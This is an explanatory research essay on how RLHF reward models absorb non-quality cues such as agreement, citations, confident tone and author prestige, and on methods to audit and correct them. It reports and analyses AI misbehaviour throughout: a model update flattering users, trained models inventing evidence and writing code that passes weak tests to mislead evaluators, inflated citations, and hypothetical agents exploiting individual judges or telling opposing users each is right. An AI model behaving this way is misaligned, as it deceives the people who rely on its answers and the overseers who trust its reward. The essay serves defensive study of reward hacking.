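OpenAI's checks before the release mostly missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went with the users' verdict. That verdict was a poor check on a model that had learned to win users' approval, and OpenAI later said it had made the wrong decision.

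OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is strong evidence that the update made the model more flattering, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs signal contributed.

### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose that the starting model agrees with the mistake in a share p of its answers, and that every agreeing answer earns Δ points more than every correcting one. With β as the weight of the drift penalty, ideal training changes the share to p′, where

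$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If Δ and β are both 1, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time before training will agree 40 percent of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time will reach only 2.7 percent. The same biased reward therefore does much more harm when the starting model already agrees fairly often.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-reward answer from a larger set increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

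These reward models favored the correction more often than not. Even so, a model agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after RLHF than before.

Subtracting Δ from the reward of every agreeing answer would cancel the change in the formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty is the smallest correction that prevents an increase in agreement. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as mentioning only evidence that supports the user's view.

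They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to favor answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who asked the questions. Nobody has tested this conjecture by having the people who asked and independent raters rate the same answers, though the experiment seems cheap to run.

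### When wrong answers become more convincing

An earlier experiment seemed to show that RLHF teaches models to mislead people about facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers or programs, and how much their overall approval rose. The first two rows use different reward models.

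| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | | 18.3 points higher | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models made up evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

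This evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the truncated text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so a policy trained this way could only learn to make its answers sound right.

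Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the Arena-based reward, using a newer language model and showing the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When the stories were cut short again, the new model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as its reward rose, so part of the original result also depended on the older setup. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

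The corrected experiment is encouraging for tasks where the reward model can check an answer against its source. It is less encouraging for research ideas, because Tong's judge reads an abstract with no data behind it, much as Wen's reward model read an argument without the story.

Citations can make an unsupported argument look supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, compared a model trained on example answers with the same model after further training on preference data. The measured citation count rose from 0.76 to 1.33, and the answers contained more plausible-looking authors and venues. A judge that looked only at such surface features preferred the later version in 64.7 percent of pairs, but this preference disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward model that judged this way would therefore reward the number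 of citations. The comparison doesn't establish that the reward in the actual training did so, or that plausible names increase the reward on their own.

### Which factors a policy can exploit

The table applies the three conditions for exploitation to ten factors, starting with the easiest to exploit. "Inferred" marks conclusions based on how a factor works, not on direct measurement.

| Factor | Does it affect ratings? | Can a reward model detect it? | Can a policy produce it? |
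|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | Yes, in user feedback, according to OpenAI | Yes, in tests by Shapira and colleagues | Yes, as GPT-4o did |
| Citations | Yes among general voters; researchers are choosier | Yes, they are in the text | Yes, and the number rose in training |
| Confident tone | Probably; people rely too much on confident models | Yes; Fein's five reward models penalized hedging | Yes (inferred) |
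| Fashionable topic | Yes for citations (inferred) | Yes; Tong's judge gave it as a reason | Yes, by choosing the topic (inferred) |
| Institution | Mixed; clearer at WSDM than in Nielsen's experiment | Sometimes, as with Gemini | Only an imitation (inferred) |
| Author's fame | Strongly for a Nobel laureate | Perhaps from style (inferred) | Only an imitation (inferred) |
| Nationality | Mixed; strong among Nobel nominators | Perhaps from language or topic (inferred) | Only an imitation (inferred) |
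| Personal ties | Sometimes, as at the Silver Tag | Rarely, through shared topics (inferred) | No, but it can cite likely judges (inferred) |
| Earlier verdicts | Yes; news of a rejection lowered scores | Only if the text mentions them (inferred) | Only by inventing them (inferred) |
| Order of judging | Yes, in the piano competition | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

Only agreement and citations have evidence for all three conditions, and the evidence for citations comes from separate studies. The evidence for reputation is strong for the first condition and thin for the other two. Naming a Nobel laureate as author in Huber's study changed reviewers' verdicts more than almost anything else in this literature, but nobody has trained a policy on such verdicts and measured whether it began to write like a laureate.

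### Borrowing a reputation

A policy can't acquire real credentials such as a Nobel Prize, and training can't reinforce a name that developers print on every output, because the name never varies. A policy that fills in the author line itself could write a famous name there, but developers can prevent that by deleting the line. References to "our earlier work", mentions of an enormous computing cluster, and the jargon of a leading laboratory are harder to delete, and training can reinforce them because they vary from one output to the next.

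Friendship is even harder for a model to exploit, because it depends on two particular people and their history. A standard reward model gives a text the same score no matter who will judge it later, so friendship can affect that score only through something like a shared topic.

Citing a likely reviewer is the closest imitation. Suppose the estimate of 0.23 points for cited reviewers at EC 2021 is causal, and a policy cites people who write 20 percent of all reviews. Its expected score would rise by 0.2 × 0.23, or about 0.05 points on a 5-point scale. That is tiny, but the citations take almost no effort to add, and a model can learn in training to exploit small advantages that a person wouldn't bother with.

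A model can also make its writing seem more credible by citing famous work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten language models. Among the real references, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Models may cite famous papers more often without being rewarded for it, since those papers also appear more often in their training text.

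Status explains only part of what models favor. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers with the signs of status hidden and a limited number of citations to allocate. Models from different companies favored the same papers, and the titles and abstracts were enough to predict which ones. The study did not detect this shared preference among experts who saw the same papers. It covered only one topic, so the pattern may not hold on others.

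If it does hold, training on citations has a further problem. As AI models write more of the literature, citation counts will increasingly reflect what those models tend to cite. A judge trained on the new counts would learn that bias, and an idea generator trained against the judge could learn to write titles and abstracts that exploit it.

### Agents that keep a name

Much of this protection disappears if an AI agent publishes under a lasting name. Its reputation then depends on what it did before, so it can invest in it. Suppose that one unit of reputation adds 0.5 points to each later rating and fades by 10 percent with every new work. Over a long career, gaining one unit is worth

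$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5 \text{ points}$$

Whether the agent learns to pursue those 5 points depends on how its developers train it. If they reward each work separately, as Tong and colleagues do, the reward for a work doesn't include any benefit to the agent's later reputation. If they reward the agent for its ratings over months, it is also rewarded for building a reputation.

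The AI judges that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested also favored authors with long publication records. This is a problem because good work isn't the only way to build such a record. A person needs decades to build one, but an agent could write 100 papers in a week and submit them until enough were accepted. Its record would then be a much weaker predictor of the quality of its next paper than a person's record is.

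A model that deals repeatedly with the same judges can also exploit biases that cancel out in a crowd. Suppose that half of the judges add 0.5 points for a certain feature and the other half subtract 0.5. A reward model trained on their pooled ratings learns to ignore the feature. An agent that can identify the judge can include the feature for the first half and leave it out for the second, gaining 0.25 points on average without improving its work. A model can already do this with agreement, by telling two users with opposite opinions that each of them is right.

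An agent with a memory could also trade favors with a judge, as people on the Silver Tag juries seem to have done. No experiment described here has tested this with AI agents, and the closest evidence is weak. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse, but has no evidence that it generally does. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if each round of human feedback adds pressure to agree, frequent oversight could strengthen the behavior it is supposed to correct.

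## How to detect non-quality factors in a reward signal

A Nobel laureate's name roughly tripled the odds of a favorable verdict in one experiment, while an elite university affiliation made almost no difference in another. Because the effect varies this much, a team can't rely on published values of b, the size of the bias, and has to measure it in its own raters. It also has to measure bias in the reward model and the policy, because a reward model can bring biases from pretraining and a policy can magnify a bias that was tiny in the ratings.

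### Testing the raters

The most reliable test of a cue is to decide at random which judges see it and then compare their ratings. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* calls randomized experiments that hide authors' identities the ideal standard for identifying bias in peer review. If half the judges see a famous name and half see an unknown one, the difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates how much the famous name raises or lowers a rating.

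The usual mistake is to collect too few reports. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the rejection rate from p₁ to p₂ at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

reports. The number 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80 percent. Reviewers who saw no name on Huber's paper recommended rejection 48 percent of the time. Detecting a fall to 38 percent, or to the 23 percent that the laureate's name produced, would take

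$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.2496 + 0.2356)}{0.10^2} \approx 381, \qquad\qquad \frac{7.85 \times (0.2496 + 0.1771)}{0.25^2} \approx 54$$

reports per group. (A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 384 and 57.) Huber and colleagues had just over 100 per condition, which was plenty for a laureate but could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points. If an experiment of that size finds nothing, a ten-point bias is still quite possible.

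Recording scores as well as verdicts reduces the number of reports the experiment needs. If reviewers reject whatever falls below some point on a normally distributed scale, a fall from 48 to 38 percent corresponds to a shift of about 0.26 standard deviations. The formula for comparing averages in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives about 240 reports per group to detect that shift, compared with 381 with verdicts alone.

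It is better to give every paper some reviewers who see the name and some who don't, so that differences in quality between papers cancel out. If a team instead shows the name on some papers and hides it on others, it needs more reports, because reports on the same paper are not independent. With three reports per paper and a correlation of 0.4 between them, close to that of double-blind scores at WSDM, it would need 1.8 times as many, or about 690 per group. The team should decide at random who sees the name only after reviewers have bid for papers and received their assignments without seeing names. Otherwise the two groups may differ in which papers they chose, one of the problems that Stelmakh and colleagues found in the WSDM experiment. They point out that the same kind of trial works for anything outside the manuscript, such as the review form or a paper's submission history.

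Because a team can't randomly assign friendships, it can instead randomly hide authors' names, both from reviewers who know them and from reviewers who don't. Suppose that reviewers who know an author score the paper 0.6 points higher than strangers do when the name is visible, and 0.4 points higher when it is hidden. Seeing the name accounts for the 0.2-point difference, and the other 0.4 points may reflect shared interests or a recognizable manuscript. Comparing the two groups only when names are visible would combine these effects. For example, *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites Swedish medical grants, where success rates were about 15 percent higher for applicants with a personal affiliation to committee members, but some of those applicants may have had better projects.

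A randomized trial measures only the average effect of the cue that the team thought to vary. If half of the judges favor that cue and half dislike it, the average effect can be zero.

Teams that have only old ratings must also choose how to measure reputation, and this choice can reverse the result. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* compared authors across 2,439 papers at 56 computer systems conferences, using each paper's highest-scoring author on each measure. At single-blind conferences, where reviewers see authors' names, these authors had more publications on average than at double-blind conferences (272 against 231), which might suggest that visible names help famous people. But they had fewer citations per paper (34 against 46) and a lower h-index, which combines publications and citations. Both results were statistically significant. A team should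 pick its measure before looking at the results, or report every measure.

### Searching the preference data

A team that has pairwise comparisons can regress the choices on measured differences between the two items, as researchers did with bold text and citations on public voting sites. This finds only the features that someone thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to discover features automatically.

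Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. For each feature, they give a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong, and the model writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if these labels don't match the feature's values better than chance. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

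On average across seven datasets, these features provided about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In votes from LMArena, formatting with headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles that explain the choices.

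These findings are associations, and a description can suggest the wrong cause. In one dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even where it is relevant.

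A more serious problem for expert ratings is that embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. Nobody can do this with research papers. If careful authors also write in a certain style, the regression's estimate of that style's effect will include some of the effect of their care. Including a blinded expert's score in the regression would reduce this error.

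Pairwise comparisons also can't reveal a preference about a feature that is the same in both items. If a team compares only papers from equally famous laboratories, the choices won't show whether fame affects judgments, and the data won't correct a bias toward fame that the reward model already had from pretraining.

Teams that know who wrote each item can also check which text features predict the author's reputation. A feature that predicts both reputation and votes, like the jargon in the earlier example, is a good candidate for a non-quality factor. Teams still need to test it, since famous authors may use the feature because it makes papers better.

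Recording who made each judgment also helps. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between annotators and estimated that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs to lists, although the average annotator in the dataset strongly preferred lists. The same analysis could reveal reputation cues that attract some experts and repel others. An agent that knows who its judges are could exploit those cues.

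### Swap tests when the texts are identical

A team can test a finished reward model by changing a cue in a text and scoring both versions. This is easy for names and other short labels, because the rest of the text can stay identical.

Kumar and colleagues use two measures. The first is how often the model prefers one label to another on the same answer, which would be 50 percent for an unbiased model. The second is how much the labels reduce the model's accuracy when the answers differ in quality. The two measures can give very different results. Their legal-advice model strongly preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" on identical answers, but accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points when the woman's introduction was on the worse answer and the man's was on the better one. The first measure is better for finding a bias, and the second is better for judging how many decisions it changes.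 A policy can still earn a small reward bonus from a label even when the bonus changes no decisions, so developers should also record the average difference in reward.

*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to preference pairs. It neutralizes the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer, leaves the other answer unchanged, and measures how much the reward gap between them changes and whether the preference reverses.

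Models can react to any change in wording, however, so a swap test needs a comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent of the answers, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the swap with paraphrases that change about as many words. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still found a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from biographies.

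The average signed change in reward is more informative for training than the share of answers that changed, because it shows whether the changes favor one group overall. If half of the changed answers favor men and half favor women, the reward model is unstable, but a policy trained on it has no consistent gender preference to exploit.

### When the cue is a style

Swapping a writing style means rewriting the text, and rewriting changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this by adding typos to film reviews that started with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review started with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review received these rewards:

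| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. Both have been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos, and the difference is zero. Over many reviews, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted away from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

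The double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length on several leading reward models' scores than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Some of what people call length bias may come from long answers being better in other ways.

The correction works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and if their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the cue. The first condition could easily fail for prestige. A language model might invent a larger experiment when asked to make an abstract sound like the work of a leading laboratory, and remove one when asked to do the reverse. These changes would not cancel out, so the estimate would include the value of a larger experiment.

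*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a related correction for attributes such as length and emoji. It takes the effect of the rewrite that changes the attribute and subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by locating the part of the answer that contains the feature and editing only that part. Two AI models then rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it leaves everything else unchanged. A specialist should still read a sample of the rewrites, because an AI model may miss a small change of wording that weakens a scientific claim.

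### Removing a bias inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues measure a bias in a trained reward model and then remove it without retraining. Hedging is the easiest example to use in following their method.

One method starts with pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with a hedge. It runs both answers through the reward model and records the model's internal state just before it calculates the reward. This state, h, is a list of thousands of numbers. The direction that represents hedging, p, is the average h for the hedged answers minus the average h for the direct ones, scaled to length 1.

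For any new answer, the product p·h measures how far its state lies in the hedging direction. Fein and colleagues subtract that part:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. The model then calculates the reward from h′ instead of h. In most reward models this last step is a weighted sum, r = w·h, so the correction changes the reward by

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,(w \cdot p)$$

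Suppose that each unit of hedging lowers the reward by half a point, so w·p = −0.5. A direct answer has p·h = 1 and a reward of 4.0, and the same answer with a hedge has p·h = 5 and a reward of 2.0. The correction adds back half a point per unit, so the direct answer gets 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the hedged one gets 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.5.

To remove several biases at once, they first adjust the directions so that none overlaps with another. Removing length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on a standard test of reward models only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Removing length alone reduced the oldest model's correlation between reward and length on that test from 0.61 to 0.07. When reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school math problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

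*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the individual neurons whose activity is most correlated with a surface feature and holds each one at its median value, so that differences in the feature can't affect the reward through those neurons.

Neither method has been shown to work on academic prestige. Fein's method would need pairs of manuscripts that differ only in how prestigious they sound, which brings back the rewriting problem. Prestige may also not lie along one direction. The correction worked poorly on the preference for agreeing with users because that preference overlapped with useful information, and Fein and colleagues argue that no single correction can remove a reward model's preference for particular writing styles. Sounding like a leading laboratory seems more similar to these two preferences than to a hedge at the start of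 a sentence.

### Watching what the policy does

A corrected reward model can pass every test on existing texts and still train a worse policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. A likely reason is that hedging adds length, so the penalty also discourages it.

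In the earlier model of policy training, removing one cue can strengthen another. Suppose the reward includes a second cue that earns 0.3 points per unit and, like the first, takes a tenth as much drift as quality to raise by the same amount. If total drift is capped at 0.5, the best policy raises quality by 0.48, the first cue by 2.38 and the second by 1.43. If developers then remove the first cue from the reward, the freed drift goes to quality and the second cue. Quality now rises by 0.73 instead of 0.48, and the second cue by 2.18 instead of 1.43. The correction is still worth making here because quality improves, but in Lamparth's experiment it did harm.

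Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of texts can always tell these outcomes apart, even if it uses the true quality of every text. The result of training also depends on the starting model, which such a score doesn't reflect. Among 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, they found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

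Pooling answers to different questions can also mislead. One published correction for length reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all questions. But among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. Training compares answers to the same question, so a team should measure bias among those answers.

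Lamparth and colleagues recommend a trial before the main run, using either best-of-several selection or a short period of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting models. They suggest tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user. A team training on experts' ratings should also track citations, references to famous institutions or huge experiments, and fashionable topics. It could also train a separate model to predict an author's reputation from anonymous human papers, then use it to check whether the policy's outputs increasingly resemble the work of famous authors.

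The size of a change gives a rough estimate of how much reward the cue earns. In the earlier model, a cue that earns b points per unit and has variance v across the starting model's outputs increases by y = bv/β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Rearranging gives

$$b = \frac{\beta\,y}{v}$$

With β = 1, v = 10 and an increase of 5, b is 0.5. This estimate assumes that training has reached its optimum and that the cue is unrelated to anything else the reward model rewards. A team should therefore use it to decide what to investigate first, not to measure bias.

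### Comparing the reward with blinded scores

Tracking a list of cues detects only the cues on that list. People have to judge the work itself to find out whether it is improving. At several points in training, a team can mix new outputs with outputs from the starting model, remove anything that identifies the source, shuffle them and have experts score them independently. If the reward rises while these blinded scores stay flat, the reward may be measuring something other than quality.

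Reward and quality don't have to rise equally. In the earlier example, each extra point of reward among the human-rated works goes with 0.8 points of quality, so a 3.5-point rise in a policy's reward would seem to suggest a 2.8-point rise in quality. Quality actually rises by only 1 point. Developers who see any improvement may be satisfied and never notice that most of the expected gain is missing.

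Scores can also look flat because there are too few of them to reveal an improvement. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a team needs about 63 scores per group. For an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 393. Experts often find direct comparisons easier. If they prefer the trained policy's work 60 percent of the time, the team needs about 194 comparisons for the same chance of detecting that preference. Gu's experiment on research taste had 30 comparisons per researcher, enough to reliably detect only a preference of about 75 percent or more, so its near-even results don't show that training failed.

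A policy's blinded scores can fall short of its reward for reasons unrelated to reputation, because reward models also make ordinary mistakes, which training exploits. To separate the causes, developers could train a second policy on ratings from judges who never saw the names. If its blinded scores fall equally short of its reward, the names shown to the original judges don't explain the first policy's shortfall.

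The experts should also get more information than the reward model had. If both rate only an abstract, the same invented result can raise both ratings. For research ideas, the best check is to carry out a random sample of them. This is slow and expensive, but persuasive writing is unlikely to affect the results.

Later events, such as retractions and citations, can help check judgments of human work, but they need careful interpretation. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* reports that in the social sciences and humanities, 79 percent of articles but only 13 percent of retracted articles had gone through double-blind review. Taken literally, these figures mean that articles that hadn't gone through double-blind review were more than 20 times as likely to be retracted. Blinding can't plausibly have an effect that large, so the journals must have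 differed in other ways. Retractions also identify only the worst papers. Citations cover more papers but depend partly on fame, a weakness shared by the outcome test at ICLR.

### What blinding cannot remove

*The cases for and against double-blind reviews* argues that if well-known authors succeeded only because of better work, they would do just as well with their names hidden. But an advantage that remains after blinding doesn't prove better work, because it may also come from a fashionable topic or a style that reviewers associate with good laboratories. About two thirds of the gap between top and other institutions at Cosyne remained after blinding, and nobody knows how much of that reflected quality.

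If blinded experts like the same prestigious style as the original raters, a policy that learns the style will raise both the reward and the blinded scores, so comparing them won't reveal this bias. To help detect it, researchers could ask the experts, after scoring, to guess whether each work came from a famous institution. If their guesses predict their scores better than the true institution does, the impression of prestige is probably influencing the scores, although the experts might also guess "famous" because they thought the work was good.

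Rewriting every work in plain language before the experts read it, as Gu and colleagues did for their reward model, removes much of the style. It also removes evidence of clear writing, which is part of the quality of an essay, though not of a research idea. Rewriting can't remove the topic, so the simplest protection is to assign topics and compare only works on the same one, which keeps a policy from earning reward by choosing popular topics. Comparing only works by the same author doesn't solve the problem of fame, since a judge can do well on those comparisons and still favor the more famous author when the authors differ.

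### The cost of removing a useful cue

Some cues should keep part of their influence on the reward. Fein and colleagues tested this with stated confidence. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first, and whether it preferred that answer labeled with low, medium or high confidence. They then measured the correlation between the two. The table shows this correlation for two reward models as the correction gets stronger.

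| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full correction doubled the first model's correlation but removed most of the second model's. The second model already gave confidence a fairly sensible weight, so the correction discarded useful information. A team has to choose the correction strength for each model and cue.

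Accuracy on the original ratings is the wrong guide for deciding which cues to remove, since it favors reward models that have learned the raters' biases. Blinded scores are a better guide, but relying on them still gives too much weight to cues that the policy can easily imitate, such as confidence or a prestigious tone. I would accept some loss of accuracy to remove the effect of tone, but would be slower to remove a cue like a link to working code, which a policy can produce only by doing some of the work.

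### A minimal audit

A team about to train on expert ratings could do the following for much less than the cost of the ratings themselves.

1. Before collecting anything, list the cues that judges might respond to and hide the ones that can be hidden. Save each judge's first score, an anonymous judge number and a record of what the judge could see.
2. Run a small randomized trial of the most worrying cue. About 90 reports per group will detect a 20-point change in a rejection rate near 50 percent. Report the confidence interval, so that nobody mistakes a weak test for a clean result.
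3. Search the preference data for features that predict both votes and the author's reputation. With 32 features, expect one or two false alarms at the 5 percent level.
4. Run swap tests on the reward model with a few hundred works, using paraphrases as the comparison for names and double rewrites for style.
5. Do a short trial run from two starting models and measure how each cue changes among answers to the same request.
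6. Have experts who took no part in the original ratings make about 200 blinded comparisons between the trial policy and its starting model. Decide beforehand what result would stop the main run, and repeat the comparison during it.

If there is money for only one of these, it should go to the blinded comparisons. They can show that reward rose without an improvement in quality, even when nobody thought to list the cue that caused it, though they won't identify that cue.
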